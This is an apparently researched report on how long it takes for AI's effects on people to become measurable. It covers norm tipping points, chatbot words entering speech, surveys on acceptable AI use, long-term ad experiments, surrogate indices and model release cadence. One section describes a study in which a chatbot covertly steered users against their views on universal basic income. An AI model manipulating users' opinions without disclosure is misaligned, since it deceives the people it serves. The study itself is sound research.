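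## How long do shared norms and opinions take to shift?

A norm is a behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of it. A norm therefore changes only when other people change too, whereas a doctor can lose a skill whatever her colleagues do. At the clinic, doctors read the notes before opening the AI assistant partly because their colleagues do and would think less of someone who didn't. A doctor who privately considers this a waste of time may keep doing it for years, then stop within a week once she notices that others have stopped.

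This makes norms hard to study one person at a time. Suppose researchers gave the assistant to 500 doctors who each worked alone, and followed them for five years. They could learn a lot about trust, habits and skills, but nothing about norms, because these doctors would have no colleagues to imitate or offend. If all 500 worked in one hospital, a norm could develop, but the researchers would have only one observation of a norm, not 500.

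### Tipping points

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues created small norms and then tried to overturn them. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, each person got a random partner from their group, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

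In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of members, and on average only 6% of the other people were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and most of the others switched only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a simple rule in which people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and choose whatever would have worked best in them. The table shows the results of a version of this rule for a very large hospital group in which some doctors always open the assistant before reading the notes. The other doctors read the notes first at first, but after every 12 colleagues they work with, they do what most of those 12 did, or choose at random if the 12 were evenly split.

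| Colleagues each doctor has worked with | Others who have switched, if 20% always open the assistant first | Others who have switched, if 25% do |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2% | 8% |
| 96 | 2% | 12% |
| 144 | 2% | 19% |
| 192 | 2% | 74% |
| 204 | 2% | 99% |

Each doctor who switches makes the new practice more common among the colleagues that other doctors meet. At 20% this feedback is too weak to matter, but at 25% it builds slowly and then accelerates sharply. Researchers who stopped after 144 colleagues and extended the recent trend in a straight line would predict that a little under 30% of doctors would have switched by 204 colleagues, when the true figure would be 99%.

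The 25% threshold will not apply everywhere. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Nobody in the experiment was attached to the names, whereas a doctor may believe that reading the notes first protects her patients. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* calls it a major challenge to forecast when a society will reach its threshold, because researchers have had too little experimental data to compare the competing models.

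### Chatbot words in human speech

Vocabulary provides the best-dated evidence that AI has changed a shared convention. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its early versions overused words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation, up to April 2026.

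The researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by blending the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, with a confidence interval of 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, it was slightly less common than the estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no similar change when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, which makes a coincidence less likely.

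One person can pick up a word much faster. In another experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted beyond the session, but it suggests that the year or more in the podcast data was mostly the time chatbots took to reach enough people, rather than the time each person needed to change.

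Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell below the estimate, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 30% in business ones. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have avoided it, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Researchers who compared only 2022 with 2026 would conclude that ChatGPT had made "delve" rarer.

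Yakura and colleagues first posted their study in September 2024, 22 months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5, the model most people had been using, as the free default that May. So even this quick, harmless and unusually easy change became known only after the model that probably caused it had been replaced.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller change in 1,326 podcast episodes, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty AI-linked words became about 23% more common overall, while their synonyms became about 3% more common, a rise that could be chance. They leave the cause open because they compared only two periods and language changes for many reasons.

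The changes in writing are larger but are weaker evidence about people, because the words may come straight from a chatbot. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found excess AI-linked vocabulary in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that such words became about 130% more common between 2015 and 2025 in both the abstracts and the main text of scientific papers. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a smaller change in news articles, where AI-linked words became 15% more common on average between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while comparable words became 4.5% less common. In eight of the languages, the AI-linked words became less common.

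### When people think using AI is acceptable

Surveys can measure approval directly. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT have used…* reports a survey of American teenagers from autumn 2023, and its *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* reports the next one, a year later. The table's acceptability figures cover only teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT. Pew published the 2024 figures as shares of all teenagers, so the table divides them by the 79% who had heard of it.

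| | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT for schoolwork | 13% | 26% |
| Acceptable for researching new topics | about 70% | 68% |
| Acceptable for solving maths problems | 39% | 37% |
| Acceptable for writing essays | about 20% | 23% |

Teenagers' use of chatbots doubled in a year, but their views about what is acceptable hardly changed. Researchers who inferred from the rise in use that the norm had shifted would have been wrong. What teenagers expect their peers to do may be changing faster than what they approve of. In a later Pew Research Center survey, about a third said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat "extremely often" or "very often".

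British undergraduates have changed their views more. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), 15% thought it acceptable to put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. The share who had done so rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. The margin of error is about three points, so the nine-point rise in approval between 2025 and 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance.

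But the share of these students who accepted using AI to explain concepts fell from 66% to 58% over the same three surveys. The list of possible answers changed each year, and those changes could explain part of either trend. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), a survey of perceptions of AI in higher education, reduces this problem by keeping its core questions the same for three years.

Many people hide their use of AI at work. In a 2024 survey reported by Salesforce, 48% of desk workers said they were uncomfortable admitting to their manager that they had used AI for common tasks. Some felt it was cheating, and some feared seeming less competent. Their worries may be justified, since evaluators in a study by the software company Atlassian rated people who disclosed AI use as lazier and less principled.

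Scientists seldom disclose their use of AI either. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 show signs of AI use, or at least 36% under more conservative assumptions. Only 0.81% of that year's papers disclosed it, although many journals ask authors to do so.

Undisclosed AI use could delay a change in norms and then make it abrupt. In Centola and colleagues' model, people respond to what they see others do. An astronomer who reads a hundred recent papers will find about one that discloses AI use, although more than 50 probably involved it. She may keep thinking that her colleagues disapprove, even if most of them use AI. If every journal began enforcing disclosure, she could learn otherwise within a few months.

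### Which of these changes are harmful?

A podcast host's use of "delve" doesn't make anyone worse off. Almost all of the astronomers who disclosed AI use said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing, which can help people who write in a second language. Invented references would be a harm, but researchers would have to count those separately.

Some cases are more controversial. A teacher who thinks students learn to reason by writing essays will see the rise from 3% to 15% as a loss. Another may think students should practise the way they will work after university. More data on how many students approve won't settle this disagreement, though data on what students can do might help.

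A change in norms can also affect whether people report a harm. If most students come to see pasting in AI text as normal, they may complain about it less, even if they are learning less. Researchers can guard against this by choosing in advance an outcome that doesn't depend on whether people approve of the practice, such as how well students write an essay without AI. In a clinic, they could count missed diagnoses rather than ask doctors whether they mind colleagues skipping the notes.

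### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Unlike a norm, an opinion can belong to a person even if nobody around her shares it. But if chatbots gradually changed the opinions of millions of people, those people's expectations of one another would probably change too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions without announcing its purpose.

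They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

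The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points, with an interval from 17 to 25. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

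One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up the policy. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every group's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Members of that group had about two conversations each that touched on the policy, typically with 54 words about it per conversation. That is roughly 120 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation.

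The rarity of covert argument explains only part of why it had less effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people who actually received it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark may be less convincing than a sustained argument. The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation, because people answered straight afterwards, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old.

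Nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, about 13 of its 21 points would have remained after three weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

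These results suggest that, for this kind of influence, what the chatbot says matters more than how many weeks people spend with it. Weekly surveys of the covert group showed no sign of an effect building up over the eight weeks, and one concentrated conversation had a far larger effect. A company could therefore measure in an afternoon how persuasive its model is, but it would need a field study to learn how often the model persuades people in ordinary use.

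An eight-week study can't rule out an effect that takes years, or one that spreads from person to person. Velez and colleagues recruited their participants by inviting nearly five million people, so most participants' friends were probably not in the study. If a popular chatbot argued for the policy with everyone, people would also influence each other. Suppose the chatbot moves everyone by one point directly, and each person then moves half a point for every point that the people around them move. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. If each person moves nine-tenths of a point instead, the total is 10 points.

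The experiment also tested a restrained form of persuasion. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or tell it to raise the subject more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Do norms fit the argument for a fixed wait?

There is little evidence that harmful changes in norms take a fixed minimum time to appear, even though many people have to change before a norm does. People can copy a word within minutes or switch conventions after a dozen encounters, so the speed of the change depends largely on how quickly a product spreads and how visible its use is. Both can vary between products, and better models may spread faster.

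But this evidence is biased towards quick changes. ChatGPT is four years old, so researchers could not yet have observed a change in norms that takes ten years. Most of the norms they have studied are also new ones about AI, which people may give up more easily than older norms about honesty, privacy or when to trust a doctor.

The argument is stronger for identifying what caused the change. A survey could show in June that doctors across the hospital group had stopped reading the notes first. To find out whether the assistant was the cause, researchers would need whole clinics that had never had it, and these become harder to find as the assistant spreads.

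## Can the wait be shortened?

The strong version of the claim is that if a harm depends on people adapting to a system, researchers must always wait until people have adapted. Companies that sell online advertising have had good reason to look for a way to avoid that wait. Showing more ads brings in more money this week, but over several months users may learn to ignore the ads or gradually leave. A company that waited a year to judge each change could make very few changes.

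### How Google measured slow changes in users

People who keep seeing poor ads on a search page gradually click on ads less, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they separated this slow change from the immediate effect of a new ad system. Running an ordinary comparison for longer didn't work, because the immediate effect could vary with the season and with other updates by more than the slow change.

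Their first solution was a *post-period*. For several months, one group of users gets the new system and another gets the old one. Then both groups get the old system, and researchers compare how often each group clicks. Everyone now sees the same thing, so any difference must come from what they saw before. This difference is the skilling effect, *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0), measured in clicks instead of diagnoses. But researchers can't measure it until the months of exposure are over.

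To track the change as it happened, the team added another group and drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise had the old system. Each day's group used the new system with almost no experience of it, while the long-exposed group had used it for weeks or months. The difference between the two groups is the habituation effect, *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1), which the team could measure daily.

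This design needs an enormous supply of near-newcomers, so a hospital would struggle to copy it. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) adapted it for a social network in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. They had about a million members in each long-exposed group and about 50 million in the daily pool. Each member of the pool had a 0.42% chance of getting the altered feed.

Google's team plotted the results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Users' readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves were roughly exponential, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well.

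The team then used a collection of these studies, most of them about three months long, to build models that predict the slow change from measurements in a short test. Their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) identifies the main cause of that change as the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Google applied the findings to its ad auction and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

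Readiness to click on ads is an adaptation, and Google no longer had to wait the full time to estimate it after every change to the system. This is enough to refute the strong version as a universal claim. But the models were based on very few data points, because each one required a three-month study, and they left out changes to the interface, which Hohnhold and colleagues found much harder to understand. This omission matters for AI because much may depend on how easily a product lets people accept an answer without reading it.

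### A bigger sample instead of a longer one

If a harm grows along a curve like Google's, some of it is there in the first weeks, and a large enough study can detect it. Suppose that the share of the final effect visible after *t* days is

share = 1 − e^(−*t*/90)

The figure of 90 is assumed for illustration. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so an effect half the size takes four times as many people to detect.

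| Day of test | Share of final effect visible | Sample needed, compared with a test of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 180 times |
| 28 | 27% | 14 times |
| 90 | 63% | 2.5 times |
| 180 | 86% | 1.3 times |

A study that could detect the full effect with 500 people would therefore need about 7,000 to detect it on day 28. The maker of a popular chatbot could easily find that many users, but colonoscopy researchers could not find that many doctors, since the Polish study had only 19.

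Adding people to a study doesn't help if the effect starts only after a delay. Suppose doctors keep checking the assistant's proposals until it has gone 60 days without an obvious mistake, and then stop. A study on day 28 would find no effect, even with seven million doctors. Norms close to a tipping point behave almost this way, because very little changes for a long time before most people switch.

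Even when an effect grows gradually, a large early study can detect it but can't show how big it will become. Suppose doctors' unaided accuracy has fallen by 1.6 percentage points on day 28. On the 90-day curve, that is 27% of an eventual 6-point loss. But the eventual loss would be 2.6 points if the 90 in the formula should be 30, and 22 points if it should be 365.

Adding an earlier measurement hardly helps to tell these curves apart. On day 14 the loss would have been 0.98 points on the fastest curve, 0.86 on the middle one and 0.82 on the slowest, so distinguishing the last two would mean measuring accuracy to within a few hundredths of a point. To choose between the curves, someone must already have followed a similar change for long enough to know its rate.

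### A short test that was wrong by a factor of three

A rate borrowed from another product may be wrong. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. Starting in June 2014, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to groups that heard different numbers of ads, and kept them in those groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the fewest.

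The gap between the groups' listening grew gradually and settled only after 12 to 15 months. By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2%. Goli and colleagues calculate that a test lasting a month or two could have understated listeners' sensitivity to ads by a factor of three. Part of that underestimate may arise because Pandora phased in the changes over the first six weeks, so a short test would have given listeners little time with the full difference. But the effect kept growing for most of a year after that.

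If Pandora had stopped after two months, with a third of the effect visible, and corrected its result using the 90-day curve, it would have estimated the final effect at about two-thirds of its true size, because on that curve nearly half of the effect should be visible by then. This is better than using the uncorrected two-month result, but still a large error.

The effects of one change can also settle at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on listening took over a year to settle and the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. An AI company therefore couldn't assume that its users' skills would settle as quickly as their trust.

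How long Pandora needed to wait depended on what it wanted to know. A short but very large test could have shown whether more ads drive listeners away, because the early estimates were already in the right direction. But to set the number of ads, Pandora needed to know the size of the effect, and that took over a year. A regulator deciding whether a harm is serious enough to act on usually needs to know its size too.

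### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Researchers don't have to wait for a harm to appear if they can predict it from an earlier measurement, called a *short-run proxy*. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several proxies into one prediction.

The method needs a short experiment on the new product and older records that include people's early measurements and their eventual outcomes. Researchers use the older records to work out how well each early measurement predicts the outcome, then weight the measurements from the experiment accordingly.

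Suppose that older records from many clinics cover doctors' habits after one month and their unaided accuracy after a year. Each 10-point drop in the share of AI proposals a doctor checks goes with a loss of 2 points in accuracy, and each minute less spent reading the notes goes with a loss of 1.5 points. In a one-month experiment, a new assistant lowers checking by 20 points and reading time by one minute. The index predicts that after a year the doctors will have lost

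(2 × 2) + (1 × 1.5) = 5.5 points

The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the product affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. If the assistant also leads doctors to stop discussing hard cases with colleagues, and this adds another three points to the loss, the real loss will be 8.5. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test the assumption with only these two sets of data. The two groups must also be comparable, so that a given drop in checking has the same consequences for the doctors in the experiment as for those in the records.

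The surrogacy assumption is hard to satisfy for a product that people keep using. A doctor keeps using the assistant after the first month, and its effect on her in month seven may not show in anything researchers measured in month one.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian scheme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomized trial in Riverside had followed 5,445 people for nine years, and the scheme raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records from three other places to build the index.

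| Months of Riverside data used | Employment effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 36 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result, so the method shortened the wait by more than seven years in this one study. Projecting the early effect forward unchanged would have given almost double the true figure, because the scheme's benefits faded.

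In the same table, the index based on three months of data predicted 1.1 points, with a margin of error of only about half a point either way, so it was precise but badly wrong. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was enough because they already had the nine-year answer. A researcher without it would not have known which row to believe. The older records, collected earlier and in another place, had also taken nine years, so someone had still had to wait.

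Records of ordinary behaviour can also mislead. Conscientious doctors may check more proposals and also study more in the evenings. The index then attributes the benefits of studying to checking. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden causes like this make estimates overstate the long-term effect, and can even produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which the early measure improves while the long-term outcome gets worse.

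### When the early measure points the wrong way

The best-known failure of a proxy comes from heart medicine. Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death, and they could count extra heartbeats long before they could count deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppression prevented deaths, using drugs including encainide and flecainide. It randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so all of them had already responded well on the short-run measure.

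After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* attributes deaths to dangerous rhythms that the drugs provoked even as they suppressed the extra beats. The drugs therefore affected survival through a route that the proxy did not measure, and surrogacy assumes that no such route exists.

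The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for then making the opposite mistake and applying CAST's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Evidence that a proxy fails, like evidence that it works, may apply only to the setting it came from.

The most tempting proxy for AI tools is how well people perform while using them, but it can fail in the same way. In Bastani and colleagues' study, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse once they no longer had it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores were too optimistic.

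Wu and colleagues also found that people who did more of the reasoning themselves while the AI was available gained more skill. Independent effort might therefore be a better early measure than assisted performance. But participants chose how hard to think, so the experiment doesn't show that a product would protect people's skills by getting them to make more effort.

Outside medicine and education, reversals seem uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But two months is short compared with Pandora's year, and workshop participants acknowledged that systematic public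 evidence is scarce.

The exceptions are more relevant to AI than the rule. The experts expect early effects to reverse when a company changes the quality of what it shows people. Facebook once removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These people were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A chatbot that gives the answer whenever someone asks is arguably another such exception, since it gives people what they want now but may leave them worse off later.

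### Can heavier use replace longer use?

Another way to save time would be to pack the same amount of use into fewer days. LinkedIn's experiment offers some support for this. Members who visited daily reacted to the new number of ads almost at once, and their behaviour then stayed much the same. Members who had not visited for a month before the test changed slowly, and their click rate eventually caught up with the daily users'. This is what we would expect if people adapt according to how many ads they have seen rather than how many weeks have passed.

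However, members chose how often to visit. Daily users may notice changes sooner because they know the site well, and the same might be true of doctors who choose to use an assistant heavily. Yan and colleagues also found that most of the long-term effects were still changing after three months, so the heavy users' quick response did not show what the eventual effect on everyone else would be.

A direct test would need three groups. The first uses a chatbot for an hour a day for 90 days, the second for three hours a day for 30 days, and the third for an hour a day for 30 days. The first two groups both get 90 hours. If the second group ends up like the first, the effect depends on hours of use and the wait can shrink by two-thirds, but if it ends up like the third, the effect depends on calendar time.

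Whether the wait can be shortened probably depends on the adaptation. Heavier use should help people learn a system's frequent errors faster, because each case brings new information. It is less likely to speed up the decay of an established skill, which depends on how long a person has gone without practice. A doctor who sees twice as many patients with the assistant this month has still gone only one month without reading notes unaided. Similarly, heavier use can't make a lonely person lose touch with friends in a month if that would normally take a year.

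Researchers might also use AI models to simulate users, but they would first have to show that the simulated users change over months as people do. That requires data from people who have used a system for months.

### Do losses within minutes predict lasting ones?

If the effects of 15 minutes with a chatbot predicted the effects of a year's use, developers could test for deskilling before release. Liu and colleagues measured a short-term loss of persistence, which they think matters because persistence is among the strongest predictors of long-term learning. They reason as with a surrogate index: AI lowers persistence, and less persistent people learn less, so AI will lower learning. As is common with surrogates, the link between persistence and learning may not be fully causal. Persistent people may learn more partly because they are more interested in the subject, and a chatbot that makes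 someone give up on a fractions problem does not necessarily make them less interested in mathematics.

A brief loss could also develop in very different ways that would look the same on the first day. Suppose a doctor's unaided accuracy is six points lower straight after using the assistant. If she recovers fully overnight, she will be no worse after a year than after a day. If one-hundredth of each day's loss stays with her, it will add up to 15 points over 250 working days.

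*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one study that found an immediate benefit from assistance but no later loss of skill. It also cites a much longer study, a working paper by Strömberg and co-authors covering 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams.

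That result points in the same direction as the short experiments, which makes it more plausible that they detect the start of a lasting loss. However, the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and agreement in direction is a weak test of whether short-term losses predict long-term ones. For a stronger test, researchers could measure the loss that each of several AI tutors causes in 15 minutes, randomly assign students to use one of them for a year, and see whether the tutors with the largest early losses also caused the largest later ones. If they did, the 15-minute test would be enough to evaluate a new tutor.

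### One long wait for each kind of harm?

This suggests a compromise between the weak and strong versions. Researchers might have to wait the full period once for each kind of harm, to find an early measure that predicts it, and could then use that measure on every later model. Athey and colleagues propose something similar for social policy, a "library" of indices that other researchers have already checked against long-term results.

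The platforms' experience supports part of this. The workshop's experts agreed that even a few long experiments are very useful for checking a proxy. But one long experiment is too few if researchers also have to build the proxy, because estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least one long experiment for each early measure in the index. The alternative is to rely on records of ordinary behaviour, but Goli and colleagues found that such methods gave biased answers at Pandora and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

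"Kind of harm" is also too broad a category. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that a proxy works well only among experiments of the same class. A proxy that predicts the effects of new notifications may be very misleading about a new ranking system, and even among notifications it can go out of date. An early warning of deskilling that works for a tool that marks polyps on a screen might be useless for a chatbot that writes diagnoses. One expert at the workshop thought more broadly defined measures could work across classes, and they may where two products change people through the same mechanism.

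Proxies can also stop working because people try to improve the proxy itself. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Similarly, an AI supplier that knew regulators were tracking how often doctors check its proposals could add a box for the doctors to tick. Recorded checking would rise to 100% without the doctors reading any more than before.

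Another difficulty is that companies usually stop an experiment early when the results look very bad, so they have much more long-run evidence about changes that worked than about changes that hurt people. Stopping is right, but a library of proxies would therefore have its biggest gaps on harmful changes, where safety researchers most need it.

Companies have also validated their proxies mainly against business outcomes. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook users who saw ads with users whom the company had shown almost none since they joined, some for up to nine years. Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. But when offered money to give it up for a month, the typical user in each group wanted about the same amount, $31 with ads and $32 without. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to how much people valued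 the service. Similarly, a chatbot company could become very good at predicting how many users will return next year without being able to predict whether they will be lonelier.

A more realistic estimate is a few full-length studies for each combination of harm and product type, plus another whenever the proxy may no longer predict the harm. This is still far fewer than one per model, and companies can test new releases with the proxy while the long studies run, as long as the studies' results hold for those later models. For harms from AI, nobody seems to have completed even one such study and used it to validate a proxy. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment for finding or checking a proxy.

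## What does the wait mean for releasing models step by step?

Companies keep releasing models while researchers run long studies. If a harm appears after six months of exposure, and researchers then need three months to analyse the data and report the results, the evidence arrives nine months after the release. The table shows how many successors the company has released by then, and how many it would have released if AI had cut the analysis to a week.

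| Release interval | Successors, with three months of analysis | Successors, with one week of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1 |
| 2 months | 4 | 3 |

If a company releases a model every year, it can use evidence about one model's harms in the next. If it releases one every two months, four successors are already out by the time the evidence arrives, and faster analysis only reduces that to three. However fast the analysis becomes, the number of successors can't fall below the exposure time divided by the release interval, rounded down.

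Anthropic currently releases a new Opus model about every two months. Its *Model deprecations* page lists the earliest date on which the company might withdraw each model. For recent models this is a year after release, which puts the 2026 Opus releases at 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September. A nine-month study that began with the February model would have produced results in early November, after four successors. If the analysis had taken only a week, the results would have come in mid-August, after three. People who switch between companies see even more changes. Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, about one every 19 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

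The February model is still available after a new release, but users may leave it. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which hosts web software, showing that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If half of a model's remaining users left every six weeks, about 5% would still be using it after six months. Vercel's customers are software teams, though, and users of a chatbot app may switch models at a different pace.

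Journal publication adds a further delay. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and withdrew it in October 2025. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 172 biomedical papers that had used the model. A third of them were published after it was withdrawn.

### When a finding holds for the next model

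Late evidence is still useful if it applies to later models. A company that releases a model every two months will release 12 successors to the original model in two years. A finding that arrives in month nine is too late for the first four but in time for the other eight. If the harm is specific to the original model, the finding helps only the people who haven't switched seven months after the first successor came out.

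Findings are most likely to carry over to newer models when the harm comes from something all the models share. Almost any chatbot will give a full answer to anyone who asks. If pupils learn less because they copy those answers, a newer model that answers as readily should have much the same effect. The harm in the Turkish school experiment depended on how the developers had set up the chatbot, and that setup could easily stay the same when the underlying model changes.

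A finding about particular errors is less likely to last, although the types of error may persist. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, for failures that users did not appear to notice. The researchers then had four newer models answer some of the same messages, and the types of failure occurred in similar proportions. Each newer model wrote only one reply per conversation, so the test would have missed failures that build up over many exchanges. Even when the types of error stay the same, a doctor using a new model may have to check different patients.

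A model's personality can change completely between versions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies Keep4o, a movement of users who wanted to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in early 2026. If people become dependent on one model's personality, a study of that model may greatly overstate or understate how dependent they will become on the next.

Some releases also change how people work. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes most new models as incremental improvements, but thinks two released in November 2025 took coding agents from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Findings about how carefully programmers checked code before then might no longer hold.

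People's surroundings can change too. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer whose sense of authorship might differ between 2025 and 2027 because her team's norms and her industry's expectations of junior staff have changed. It therefore proposes repeating studies across generations of AI.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 studies of generative AI. In 35 of them, at least one tested model already had a public successor when the study appeared, but only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. The sample was not random, so these figures do not describe the field as a whole. Iacono expects findings about trust and learning to age more slowly than rankings of what models can do, but has not tested this.

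Repeating a whole study after every release would be wasteful. Iacono suggests that researchers say which mechanism they expect to persist, then retest the parts of the conclusion that depend on the model. With the Turkish pupils, someone could check in a few minutes whether a new chatbot still gives full answers on request, but checking whether pupils still copy them would take much longer.

### Is release the best way to learn?

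Part of OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is that models have become more useful steadily, which helps safety because people can experience each improvement and adjust to it. If a company held its models back for three years and then released the latest one, users would face three years of change at once.

Releasing models in small steps helps people keep up with what AI can do, but it also leaves researchers with more versions to tell apart. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI says it might test the model in a secure setting or limit it to trusted users instead of releasing it to everyone.

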